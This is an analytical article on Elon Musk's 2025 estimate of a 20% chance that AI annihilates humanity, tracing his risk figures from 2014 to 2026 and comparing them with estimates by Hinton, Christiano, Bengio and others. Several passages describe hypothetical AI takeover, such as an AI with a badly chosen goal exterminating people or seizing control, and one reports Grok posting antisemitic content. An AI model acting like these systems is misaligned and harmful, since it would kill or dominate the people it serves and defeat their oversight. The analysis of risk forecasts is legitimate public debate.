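# Elon Musk's 2025 estimate of a 20% chance that AI annihilates humanity

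## What Musk told Joe Rogan and what the 20% leaves undefined

On 28 February 2025 Elon Musk told the podcast host Joe Rogan that artificial intelligence (AI) had roughly an 80% chance of turning out well and a 20% chance of ending in annihilation. People who work on the dangers of AI call such a figure a p(doom), meaning a person's stated probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Many researchers, executives and commentators have given one. Musk's is of particular interest because of his position. He co-founded OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, and at the time of the interview he ran a rival, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and was a special adviser to the US president.

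### The exchange

Musk made the remark late in episode #2281 of *The Joe Rogan Experience*, an almost three-hour conversation. Much of it concerned government spending and the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body that Musk led. Rogan had asked about AI's benefits, not its dangers. Sportskeeda's *Executes you if you misgender someone* places the passage at about 2:18:50 and reports that Rogan asked whether AI, "if harnessed correctly", could solve technical problems such as heat shields and new materials. When he asked, "Is there potential for a net benefit?", Musk said that there was and gave odds.

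Published versions of the answer differ slightly. ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders*, a campaign group's list of quotations, has "I think the probability of a good outcome is like 80% likely", then an ellipsis, then "only 20% chance of annihilation". Sportskeeda omits "like" and inserts "good" in brackets. It also has an ellipsis between the two figures, so neither version shows what came between them. There is little reason to doubt that both figures are Musk's. Musk Wiki's *Joe Rogan #2281*, a page of extracts from a transcript with labelled speakers, lists the 20% line among Musk's own and describes it as an aside. Its extracts do not include the 80% line, but ControlAI, Sportskeeda and a Deccan Herald news report all attribute that line to Musk.

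The setting affects how much to read into Musk's figures. He was answering a question about benefits, and he used "only" to present the 20% as good news. The 80% also looks like what remained after subtracting the 20%, rather than a separate judgement. Musk Wiki's *AI existential risk* paraphrases a 2024 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, in which Musk cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% chance of annihilation and noted, on the bright side, that this left about 80% for things going well. With Rogan, he gave the same split but put the good outcome first.

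### What a p(doom) has to specify

The term "p(doom)" started as half-joking shorthand, with the "p" taken from probability notation. The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to use it, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong. LessWrong is the discussion site of the rationalist community, a loose movement interested in sound reasoning and the long-term risks of AI. The term reached newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent researchers, including Hinton, began to warn the public.

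Critics of the term complain that two people can quote the same p(doom) and mean different things. A clear estimate specifies the event, the period in which it must happen, and the conditions it assumes. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, specified all three in 2023. Assuming someone builds powerful AI, Christiano put the chance that humanity "irreversibly messed up our future within 10 years of building powerful AI" at about 50%. Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover, a narrower event, at about 20%. Christiano's p(doom) could therefore be given as 50% or 20%, depending on what counts as doom.

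Conditions can move a number just as far. If catastrophe can come only from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental work, then

P(doom) = P(superintelligence is built) × P(doom, if it is built).

An unexplained 20% could be the overall risk of annihilation or the risk if superintelligence arrives. For someone who thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving within the forecast period, the first reading implies a 40% chance that it would be fatal if it arrived, and the second implies an overall risk of 10%.

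Musk's remark comes closest to defining the event. "Annihilation" most naturally means that everyone dies, and elsewhere in the interview Musk spoke of an AI that would "annihilate all humans". But when arguing for a settlement on Mars, he also said that "maybe we annihilate ourselves" through nuclear war, which could wreck civilization and still leave a great many survivors. Human extinction is the best reading of the 20%, though not the only one that Musk's usage allows.

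Musk attached no time horizon to the 20% estimate, and Rogan did not ask for one. Musk did say that AI would be smarter than all humans combined by around 2029 or 2030, but a catastrophe could follow a month or a century later. When Senator Ted Cruz asked him for a time horizon in March 2025, in an exchange about killer robots, Musk said five to ten years.

The least clear part of the estimate is what it assumes. Musk clearly expected superintelligence to arrive, so for him the overall risk and the risk given superintelligence would be nearly the same. A listener who doubts that anyone will build it soon would need to know which of the two he meant before using the 20%. Rogan's question also included the phrase "if harnessed correctly". Taken literally, this makes 20% the risk in a world that handles AI well, and the risk in a careless world would be higher. Musk probably did not mean that,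 but it is unclear from his answer whether he was allowing for future regulation and safety research or assuming there would be none.

### Two outcomes and nothing between them

Musk also told Rogan that the future would be "either super awesome or super bad", and not "something in the middle". His estimates of 80% and 20% add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for a future in which AI cures most diseases but also puts most people out of work, or makes a few countries rich and leaves the rest under their control. Even if "like 80%" was a round number, that leaves only a few percentage points for such cases.

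If an AI can outthink all of humanity, its aims will largely decide what happens to everyone, and a modest difference in those aims could make an enormous difference to the result. This makes the range of possible results wide, but it doesn't make very good or very bad results more likely than those in between. A very powerful system might keep people safe and comfortable while making every important decision for them. Several such systems under different owners might check one another and leave the world about as mixed as it is now.

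Musk has also described futures that are neither annihilation nor obviously super awesome. Axios' *Elon Musk* reports an earlier interview in which he compared humanity's prospects with those of gorillas and chimpanzees, which survive in small habitats because humans, who are smarter, took the rest. He called this "one possible outcome for us". The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us* quotes him telling Cruz that goods and services would become close to free, and that "the challenge will be fulfillment".

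The Rogan interview itself contains the hardest case for the two-outcome claim. Musk worried about a "super oppressive, like, woke nanny AI that is omnipotent", which he called "a miserable outcome". EssentiallySports quotes him as adding that this AI would "execute you if you misgender someone". In Sportskeeda's version, he also calls this "one of the possible outcomes". Humanity would survive under such a tyrant, because the AI would kill offenders and rule everyone else, perhaps forever.

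This outcome cannot belong to the 80%, since Musk calls it miserable. If it belongs to neither figure, the figures do not add up, because 80% and 20% leave no room for a third outcome. The charitable reading is that it belongs to the 20%. In that case "annihilation" was a loose label for everything super bad, and the chance of actual extinction is below 20% by however much Musk would give to tyranny. This reading brings the 20% close to the chance of what philosophers call an existential catastrophe, which is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future, including a permanent loss of control to AI. Anyone who quotes Musk as giving a one-in-five chance of human extinction is choosing the stricter reading of "annihilation", which gives a higher extinction risk.

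### The misgendering example

Musk described one way AI could annihilate humanity. Developers train an AI to regard misgendering as "the worst thing that could possibly occur", and the AI looks for the best way to prevent it. Rules and punishments would make misgendering rarer, but it could still happen as long as people were alive. The AI ranks nothing, including human extinction, as worse than misgendering, so it kills everyone to make misgendering impossible.

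Suppose the AI in the story assigns badness *M* to misgendering happening at all and badness *D* to the death of all humans, and let *p* be the chance that misgendering happens if humans live. Sparing humanity then has an expected badness of *p* × *M*, and killing everyone has a badness of *D*. With eight billion people, *p* is practically 1, so the AI kills everyone only if *M* is greater than *D*. A strong dislike of misgendering would not be enough, because its makers would have to build a system that treats a single instance as worse than the death of every human.

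The story also assumes that the AI has the means to kill everyone, that nobody can correct it or switch it off once its plan becomes visible, and that it takes its ranking literally, with no other values to hold it back. The last assumption came up during the conversation. PolitiQuote's *Elon Musk* has an automatic transcript, which does not separate the speakers, of a nearby passage about an AI ordered to accept only "a diverse outcome". Such an AI might find too many white men in power and execute them, which would again be murder and not extinction. The passage continues: "Assuming that these things don't have empathy, which is why should they?"

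The choice of misgendering reflects Musk's politics, but the argument works with any goal that outranks human life and that humans get in the way of. Musk had made the general point years before, in a clip from a Werner Herzog documentary that Fortune (2016) published. He said the biggest risk was an AI that follows "the will of people that establish its utility function", rather than one with a will of its own. A utility function is the rule by which a system scores outcomes as better or worse, and a badly considered one could lead to a bad outcome "even if its intent is benign". In 2024 he gave Fridman the example of HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to bring the astronauts to a monolith without letting them know about it, and it satisfies both conditions by killing them.

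Musk has also proposed a route to extinction that doesn't depend on an AI taking a goal too literally. On Rogan's show in October 2023, according to the Chinook Observer's *Elon Musk reveals his greatest fear about artificial intelligence*, he suggested that an AI might form the opinion that it would be better to have no people in the world than eight billion, and "engineer that outcome". Extinction would then be the AI's goal, whereas in the misgendering example it is a means to another goal. Musk did not explain how an AI would cause it.

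The misgendering example shows how a well-meant instruction can go wrong, but it gives no reason to put the probability at 20% rather than 2% or 60%. It describes one way that annihilation could happen, but not how often developers would make such a gross mistake, how likely they would be to catch it, or how many other ways there are.

### Truth-seeking as the remedy

Musk's answer to the danger is an AI that seeks the truth. He described Grok to Rogan as "at least aspirationally a maximally truth-seeking AI", even where the truth is "politically incorrect", and said he wanted an AI that would not treat misgendering as worse than nuclear war. He argued this more fully in the 2024 Fridman interview, calling adherence to truth the most important property an AI could have. He saw danger in forcing a model to lie, even slightly and with good intentions.

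Part of this is sensible. People cannot easily supervise a system that has learned to deceive them, and a system with a distorted picture of the world will make bad decisions whatever its goals. But knowing what is true does not determine what to value. The AI in Musk's own example makes no factual mistake, since a world without humans would contain no misgendering. Making it more truthful would not change *M* or *D*, and might help it find a faster way to eliminate humans.

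Musk could reply that "misgendering is worse than nuclear war" is false, so an AI devoted to truth would reject it. That reply assumes that value judgements can be true or false, which philosophers dispute, and that an AI could discover the true ones and would then act on them. An AI might work out correctly what humans consider good and still be indifferent to it. Making an AI seek truth therefore works as a remedy only if someone has already made it care about human life, which is the problem the remedy was meant to solve.

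Musk himself seems to have recognized that truth alone is not enough. By January 2026, in the conversation transcribed in StationLM's *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis*, he was also calling for curiosity and a sense of beauty, which are closer to values than to knowledge. He said truth would keep AI "from going insane", curiosity would lead it to foster sentient life, and a sense of beauty would make for "a great future". But this list includes no reason for a curious AI to prefer a flourishing humanity to a small, well-documented sample of people. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged Musk "more confused than ever" about how to set goals for AI.

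### Rogan's retelling

Rogan and Musk both later described the bad outcome more loosely, without the word "annihilation". A few weeks after the interview, on episode #2285, the comedian Andrew Schulz asked Rogan whether AI worried him. Rogan cited Musk's odds as a 20% chance that "everything goes sideways" and an 80% chance of "an overall net good for humanity", according to Sportskeeda. Later in 2025, PolitiQuote records, Musk called the bad outcome a "not awesome situation like Terminator", a reference to films in which human survivors are still fighting the machines.

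The percentages stayed the same, but the outcomes attached to them had changed. "Sideways" covers anything from extinction to a bad decade. "Net good", which is close to the phrase in Rogan's original question, is much weaker than "super awesome" because a net good can include a great deal of harm. The 80% therefore now included the middle ground that Musk had ruled out. Rogan then compared the odds to Russian roulette with two bullets in ten chambers and said that they made him nervous. The fraction is right, but Russian roulette involves a known event at a known moment, on the condition that someone pulls the trigger, and Musk had not specified an event, a moment or a condition.

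## Musk's stated risk figures from 2014 to 2026

Musk put the risk from AI at 10–20% almost a year before he gave Rogan the 20% figure, and he returned to that range within three weeks of the Rogan interview. His best-known earlier warnings included no number. In two widely reported appearances in 2026, he gave no new figure. He sidestepped the question when an interviewer asked about his 10–20% estimate, and later he attributed a figure of 10% to rival labs.

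| Date | Occasion | What Musk said | Event | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Public remark | "We are summoning the demon" | None specified | None |
| 2018 | SXSW festival | AI is far more dangerous than nuclear weapons | None specified | None |
| March 2024 | Abundance Summit | 10–20% | AI will "end humanity" | None reported |
| August 2024 | Lex Fridman's podcast | 10–20%, citing Hinton | Annihilation | None reported |
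| October 2024 | Investment summit, Riyadh | "Could be 10% to 20%" | AI "goes bad" | None reported |
| 28 February 2025 | Joe Rogan's podcast | 20% | Annihilation | None |
| 17 March 2025 | Ted Cruz's podcast | "20% likely, maybe 10%" | Killer robots annihilate humanity | Five to ten years |
| June 2025 | Y Combinator talk | 10–20%, agreeing with Hinton | Annihilation | None reported |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 launch | AI will most likely be good | AI is bad for humanity | None reported |
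| 2025 | X Takeover event | 10%, against "80%, maybe 90%" for "awesome" | A "situation like Terminator" | None reported |
| 23 July 2026 | *The Economist* interview | The risk is "not zero" | Killer robots end humanity (interviewer's wording) | Ten years (interviewer's wording) |
| September 2026 | All-In Summit | Rival labs speak of 10% | AI destroys humanity | None reported |

### Early warnings and the pause letter

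Musk's most quoted line about AI is probably "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon." *马斯克：值得承担致命AI风险，AI最有可能带来全民富足* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家 that includes a short chronology of his views, dates the line to 2014 and his comparison of AI with nuclear weapons to 2018. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon*, still presented the line as a quote of the day twelve years later.

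Neither remark can be converted into odds. Someone who gives AI a 2% chance of killing everyone could sincerely call it more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and so could someone who gives it 50%. The remarks therefore don't show whether Musk was more or less worried in 2014 than when he spoke to Rogan.

His actions in 2023 are more informative, although they conflict. In March he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks. The letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In July he announced xAI, a new lab that would have to build such systems to compete.

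The two acts are compatible if Musk wanted everyone to stop and joined in when nobody did. He gave roughly that account in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), saying he had long declined to take part in AI, except by creating OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which then had "more or less a monopoly". Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to start their own company, so his attempt to balance one powerful lab helped produce two more. "It seems like my actions have really accelerated AI", he said, adding that he had not intended this.

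A less generous reading is that Musk signed a letter that would have held back other AI companies while he prepared to compete with them. Whatever his motive, in March 2023 he was publicly asking for a halt to the most advanced work and had not yet put the risk at 10–20%.

### The 10–20% range

At the Abundance Summit in March 2024, Musk said there was "some chance" that AI would end humanity, and put it at 10–20%. According to Windows Central's *AI safety researcher warns there's a 99.999999% probability AI will end humanity*, he still wanted development to continue, because "the probable positive scenario outweighs the negative scenario". Musk was therefore already giving this range, and the reassurance that usually follows it, eleven months before the Rogan interview.

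He repeated the range in October 2024 at the Future Investment Initiative in Riyadh. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*, quotes him as saying that AI was "most likely going to be great", but that the chance "that it goes bad" could be "10% to 20%". He also called AI "a significant existential threat". His company xAI had raised $6 billion earlier that year and was reportedly in talks to raise more at a valuation of about $40 billion.

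The number stayed the same between the two summits, but the event did not. AI could go bad in many ways without ending humanity, for instance by helping a government to suppress all opposition. Every future in which AI ends humanity is also one in which it goes bad, so

P(AI ends humanity) ≤ P(AI goes bad).

The two probabilities are equal only if AI has almost no chance of going bad in a way that people survive, such as the "nanny AI" that Musk described to Rogan. Most likely, he has one number in mind for a bad outcome and describes that outcome differently each time.

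The range may not have started as his own calculation either. Musk has repeatedly presented it as agreement with Hinton, first with Fridman in 2024 and again at an event for young founders at Y Combinator, a start-up investor. Founderboat's *Elon Musk CEO Tesla / SpaceX / xAI* (2025) dates that event to June 2025. According to Podex's summary of the talk, he put the probability of human annihilation at 10–20%, "agreeing with Geoffrey Hinton". It is reasonable to borrow an estimate from someone who knows the field better, but Musk's number then adds little independent evidence to Hinton's, and people who treat the two as separate expert opinions are partly counting the same opinion twice.

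### Ted Cruz's podcast

Musk gave his most specific forecast on *Verdict with Ted Cruz*, the podcast that the Texas senator hosts with Ben Ferguson. Accounts of the forecast differ on the date, the number and the time horizon.

Sources disagree on the date of the conversation, but the transcript supports March 2025. TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026), published in September 2026, places it "back in January". The Singju Post (2025), which published the full transcript, gives the episode's premiere date as 17 March 2025. In the transcript, the hosts introduce the episode, at the White House, as a discussion of the president's first 50 days in office. Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, so those 50 days ended around 10 March, which doesn't fit a conversation in January of either 2025 or 2026.

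When Cruz asked how real the prospect was of "killer robots annihilating humanity", Musk probably answered "20 per cent likely, maybe 10 per cent". The Spectator reported those words in the week of the interview, and Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on ‘The View’* has the same wording. The Singju Post's transcript has "Likely, maybe 10%", which makes little sense as an answer and probably omits the opening "20%". Musk then called the glass "80 to 90% full", which fits the fuller version because it leaves 10–20% empty. The programme's own notes, Verdict with Ted Cruz's *A Look Inside Elon Musk's Vision*, mention only a 10% chance of catastrophe within a decade, perhaps because their writer worked from a text with a similar omission.

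Sources also differ on the time horizon. The Singju Post prints "Actually 10 years", while The Spectator and Creepy Catalog give five to ten years. In either version, Musk was saying that robots might annihilate humanity by about 2035.

That deadline ought to have lowered the number. The chance that something happens within ten years cannot be higher than the chance that it ever happens:

P(annihilation within ten years) ≤ P(annihilation at any time).

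Musk gave Rogan a 20% chance of AI annihilating humanity by any means, with no deadline. Seventeen days later he gave Cruz a chance of up to 20% for a narrower event, annihilation by killer robots, within ten years at most. Both answers can be right if he thinks nearly all the danger lies in the next decade and would come through robots. But when he explained the danger to Rogan, he described an AI with a badly chosen goal and did not mention robots, so he probably did not adjust the figure for the narrower question.

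The Cruz interview suggests that the 20% Musk gave Rogan was the top of a 10–20% range he had held since at least March 2024. If he had raised his estimate in February, he would have had to lower it again in March, and nothing in either conversation suggests that he had learned anything that would make him do so. It would therefore have been wrong to report that he had raised the risk of annihilation to 20% in February or cut it to 10% in March.

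Later in 2025, at the X Takeover event, Musk gave the figure at the other end of the range, 10%, for what he called the Terminator outcome. In PolitiQuote's automatic transcript, he first says "I think I said I think it's 80%, maybe 90% likely to be awesome". The words "I think I said" suggest that he was recalling an earlier line, which would explain why the number had changed so little.

### The Grok 4 launch

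At the July 2025 launch of Grok 4, a new version of xAI's chatbot, Musk asked whether AI would be bad or good for humanity and answered that it would most likely be good. He then said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to a bad outcome because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen" (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

In the first part of this statement, Musk repeats his familiar forecast without the percentages. In the second, he expresses curiosity about witnessing a disaster, which gives no reason to think the danger is smaller. xAI also had not solved more ordinary problems of control. The day before the launch, Grok had posted attacks on Jews and called itself "MechaHitler", and the company was still removing the posts.

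### The Economist interview

A year later Musk discussed the risk at greater length with Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*. The interview took place at a Tesla factory in Texas, and the magazine released it on 23 July 2026.

Beddoes began by asking what the world would be like in ten years. Musk said the most likely outcome was "an age of amazing abundance" in which people could have anything they could think of. He said disasters such as a world war might prevent this but did not list AI among them, although he said soon afterwards that there were "some risks, too".

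He also said that humans were unlikely to be in control by then, just as chimpanzees would not be in charge of beings far more intelligent than themselves. He said it would be "an exercise in vanity" to think that he could control such an AI, and that people should instead try to give it good values, so that it cares about humanity and wants humans to be happy. Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview*, also reports his prediction that humans will not be in charge in ten years.

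Musk's p(doom) depends on what counts as doom, which matters when comparing it with other people's. He now expects humans to lose control, and he did not suggest that they would get it back. If a permanent loss of control counts as doom, his probability would be well above 50%, not 10–20%. His figure is lower because he counts life under a benevolent AI as a good outcome. When Beddoes reminded him that he had once said humans would at best be the AI's pet Labradors, he replied that "Labradors are pretty happy creatures".

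Beddoes then brought up the 2023 letter and the Cruz interview and asked whether Musk had changed his view. Musk said he was just one of many signatories. He still saw a risk, and said, "It's not zero". But his "philosophical conclusion" was to look on the bright side, since he could see no way to stop the momentum of AI and robots. He added that he sometimes thought people "probably shouldn't press" a stop button even if they had one, because abundance for all was the most likely result.

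She asked directly whether he still thought there was a 10–20% chance that killer robots would end humanity, and he neither repeated nor rejected the figure. "Well, in the long run, we're all dead, of course", he said, and he talked about the heat death of the universe, when everything has cooled and nothing more can happen. If the universe ends that way, he said, then "it really is all about the journey, because the destination is terrible".

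Several accounts of the interview miss this distinction. CEOInterviews.AI's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026) summarizes Musk as having "maintained" the 10–20% chance, but only Beddoes gives the number in the transcript below the summary. Fong's column, *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI*, credits Musk with giving a 10–20% chance of annihilation in what looks like the same interview. Musk may well still have believed the figure, but he did not restate it in the July 2026 interview.

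Beddoes objected that ten years was much closer than the end of the universe, and asked whether Musk would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10–20% chance of blowing up and killing him. "Yes, but let's say you can't do anything about it", he answered, and said that all anyone could do was "minimize the probability of the bad outcome". IT之家 translates the "yes" to mean that he would board, but he may also have been conceding her point before changing the question. Either way, he replaced a risk he could refuse with one he could only reduce.

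The comparison also fails for a reason Musk did not mention. Someone who boards a dangerous rocket accepts a risk to their own life, usually for something they want, whereas a lab that builds a dangerous AI puts everyone's life at risk.

Musk's comment about an imaginary stop button is the clearest sign of how far he had moved. He gave two reasons for carrying on with AI. The first, that nobody can stop it, would be consistent with still wishing that somebody could, since he might simply have lost hope after the 2023 letter failed. The second was that people should probably leave the button alone even if it existed. This reverses the position he had signed in March 2023, unless he would distinguish a permanent stop from a six-month pause. He did not draw that distinction, and the words "probably" and "at times" left him some room to retreat.

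Musk's reversal does not depend on a lower estimate of the risk. He had already told the Abundance Summit in 2024 that the good scenario outweighed the bad one. He was also optimistic about the upside when he gave Cruz the 10–20% figure, promising nearly free goods and services in the same conversation. IT之家 nonetheless describes his recent predictions as markedly more optimistic, citing his 2026 remarks that saving for retirement would become meaningless and that everyone would enjoy a "universal high income". The change in 2026 was that he argued for accepting the downside when asked about it.

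His business interests may have contributed. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* calls looking on the bright side a choice that "conveniently serves his own interests", since his companies are building both AI systems and humanoid robots. It also reports that the technology can still take him from "exhilaration to terror" in a single day. Self-interest cannot be the whole explanation, because xAI was already raising billions when he gave the 10–20% figure in Riyadh. It better explains his later opposition to a stop button than the odds he gave.

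Musk still wanted to reduce the danger. He wanted the leading labs, including Chinese ones, to talk every week or two and to let competitors test each new frontier model for a week or two before release. According to Fortune's *Elon Musk says rival AI labs should peer review frontier models*, he wanted government to act only if a company failed to deal with a problem that others had flagged. He compared this to the way the film industry rates its own films. When Beddoes suggested that a system like this had to exist within six months, he said that six months was a long time.

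This proposal is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing can stop AI. If competitors and governments can delay a dangerous model, they have some control over the pace, and repeated delays would slow the whole field. Musk told Beddoes that the US government should have the power to hold back a release. He seems to accept stopping a particular model when someone has found a fault in it, but to oppose a halt based on the general risk to humanity, even though he had told Cruz that this risk was 10–20%.

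### The All-In Summit in September 2026

Musk discussed the risk again in September 2026, at a Los Angeles conference run by the hosts of the *All-In* podcast. The topic was in the news because a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just left Anthropic and accused AI labs of rushing towards superintelligence. TMZ reported that Cruz, asked about Coxon's warning on *The View*, had repeated Musk's earlier estimate of 10–20%.

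Musk replied to the fears with a joke. TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* (2026) and Haberler's *Elon Musk'tan "yapay zekanın insanlığı yok edebileceği" iddialarına esprili yanıt* (2026), both in Turkish, report him saying that he did not want to disappoint anyone, but we are all going to die one day anyway. This repeats the heat-death answer on a shorter timescale and has the same weakness. Even though each person will die some day, it still matters whether everyone dies at once and leaves no descendants. According to Haberler, he also said that it would be bad if AI took over military systems and, for example, ordered the launch of a nuclear weapon.

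Musk mentioned a 10% figure but attributed it to other companies. 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026, in Chinese) reports that Musk said the public should believe people at OpenAI and Anthropic when they call their models extremely dangerous. He found it absurd that they spoke of a 10% chance of destroying humanity and then asked investors how many IPO shares they wanted. He renewed his call for competitors to test each other's models so that labs would no longer evaluate themselves.

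He had also reposted an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wanted to slow the development of frontier AI and bring in outside evaluators, and commented that Dario was right. 澎湃新闻 reports that Musk later clarified that he agreed about the seriousness of the risk but did not endorse the whole plan for slowing down and regulating. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) groups Musk with the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters of external governance. That is accurate if "external" includes testing by rival companies, but it makes Musk sound closer to Amodei on slowing down than he was.

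His charge of inconsistency fits Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares, better than OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had ruled out going public in 2026 partly on safety grounds. It also fits Musk. SpaceX, which by then owned his AI business, had gone public before the July interview, and Beddoes observed that, judging by its prospectus, the company seemed to expect most of its revenue to come from AI. Unless he had privately abandoned his estimate by then, Musk had asked investors to buy into a technology he thought had a 10–20% chance of annihilating humanity.

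## How the 20% compares with other named estimates

The 10% that Musk attributed to rival labs probably came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). After Jacob Coxon resigned, Hubinger endorsed Coxon's warning and put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Musk's 20% is twice that minimum but not extreme, since the best-known figures run from zero to almost 100%. They vary this much partly because the people who give them have different events in mind.

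| Person | Figure | Date | Event | Time horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 20% | February 2025 | Annihilation | None | Unclear |
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer | 10–20%; over 50% on his own judgement | June 2024; range repeated October 2026 | Human extinction | "Coming decades" (2026) | None stated |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None stated |
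| Yoshua Bengio, neural network pioneer | About 20% | July 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None for the total | None; allows for AI falling short of human level |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 46% | April 2023 | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | Ten years after powerful AI arrives | Someone builds powerful AI |
| Paul Christiano | "Something like a coin flip" | November 2026 | AI takeover | Three years | Development continues at full speed |
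| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated |
| Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute | About 50% | October 2026 | Everyone dies | None for the deaths | Someone builds superintelligence |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Over 95% | Undated | Everyone dies | None | Someone builds superintelligence |
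| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.99% | Reported September 2026 | "Doom" | 100 years in one version | None stated |
| Yann LeCun, former chief AI scientist at Meta | Under 0.01% | By April 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | None | None stated |
| Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | 0% | Reported March 2024 | "Doom" | None | None stated |

Hubinger's estimate is the easiest to compare with Musk's because Hubinger specified both an event and a period, while Amodei's is much harder to compare. Amodei was asked about the probability that AI ends in disaster, and Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns 25 percent chance AI threatens job losses* describes his 25% as the chance of "AI dooming us all". But things can go really, really badly without everyone dying, so Amodei's probability of extinction could be well below Musk's, even though his 25% is higher than Musk's 20%.

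Irving's 50% estimate is conditional on someone creating superintelligence. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, wrote of "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. Later that month he gave the same number on X and stated the condition. He also wrote that people's actions over the next two to ten years would decide the outcome, but he did not forecast when the deaths would happen. He did not claim the number was precise, and chose one near the middle because the most basic disputes about AI safety remain open.

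Yudkowsky's estimate depends almost entirely on the condition that someone builds superintelligence. Lists of p(doom) figures credit him with over 95%, but the title of his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaves open whether anyone will. *The Problem* (2024), from his institute, MIRI, likewise predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if developers build smarter-than-human AI this decade, and gives no percentage. Someone who shared Yudkowsky's 95% could still put the overall risk at 20% by thinking there was only a 21% chance that anyone would build it. Musk can't reach 20% that way, because he expects superintelligence within a few years, so he and Yudkowsky disagree about what would happen once it is built.

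The most extreme estimates reflect attitude more than measurement. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) gives Yampolskiy's figure as 99.99%, but Yampolskiy has also said 99.9% and 99.999999%. The last two look similar, but they put the chance of survival at one in a thousand and one in a hundred million. Andreessen's estimate is zero. Under the rules of probability, no evidence can raise an estimate of exactly zero, so he was presumably dismissing the question.

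LeCun put the chance under 0.01% and said AI was less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid. In the newer statement that Scribner quotes, he says any estimate is a wild guess and calls doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That is a weaker claim, because nuclear war is far more likely than an asteroid of that size. LeCun may have become slightly less confident, or he may just have chosen a different comparison.

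### Two estimates with visible parts

Bengio told Australia's ABC News in July 2023 that he "got around, like, 20 per cent" for a catastrophic result, and the broadcaster listed some of what went into it. He gave a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade. He also thought it more than 50% likely that AI itself, or people using it, would turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying the two gives at least 25%, which is already more than 20%. Something else must therefore have brought the total down:

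0.5 × (more than 0.5) × r = 0.2, so r is less than 0.8.

The missing factor *r* could be the chance that such an attack succeeds, although the broadcaster did not say so.

Although Bengio's reasoning has a gap, it is more useful than a 20% figure alone because other people can replace the parts they disagree with. AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, so someone might now give human-level AI by 2033 a 90% chance. If they accepted the rest of Bengio's reasoning, they would put the risk at 36%.

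In April 2023, Christiano gave separate estimates for outcomes that most people combine. The breakdown below comes partly from *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a post on a forum for effective altruists.

| Outcome | Total | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% from AI that people build; 7% from smarter AI that those systems build later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% through a takeover; 9% in other ways, such as a more destructive war |
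| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% mass death without a takeover; 15% other ways, such as a permanent dystopia |

The three totals overlap, so they can't be added together. The 11% for deaths through a takeover is part of the 22%, which means in about half of the takeovers Christiano imagined, most people would still be alive ten years after powerful AI arrived. The middle total is closest to Musk's "annihilation" and is also 20%, but it covers the death of most people, and extinction would have to be less likely than that.

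Christiano said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, and that readers should treat his percentages as having half a significant figure. He advised against deferring to any of them, including the 15%, the only one that had much to do with his day job.

Christiano's breakdown shows which of his numbers would change if a lab announced that it could reliably control a superintelligence. Musk has never said how much of his 20% comes from loss of control and how much from misuse, war or anything else, so his listeners would not know whether the same news should lower it to 15% or to 1%.

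### Christiano's warning about the next three years

Christiano has become far more worried since 2023. He opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he called a takeover "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and hoped governments would slow it enough to lower the chance. By a takeover, he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots", and that a person who wanted to stop them would have as much chance as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

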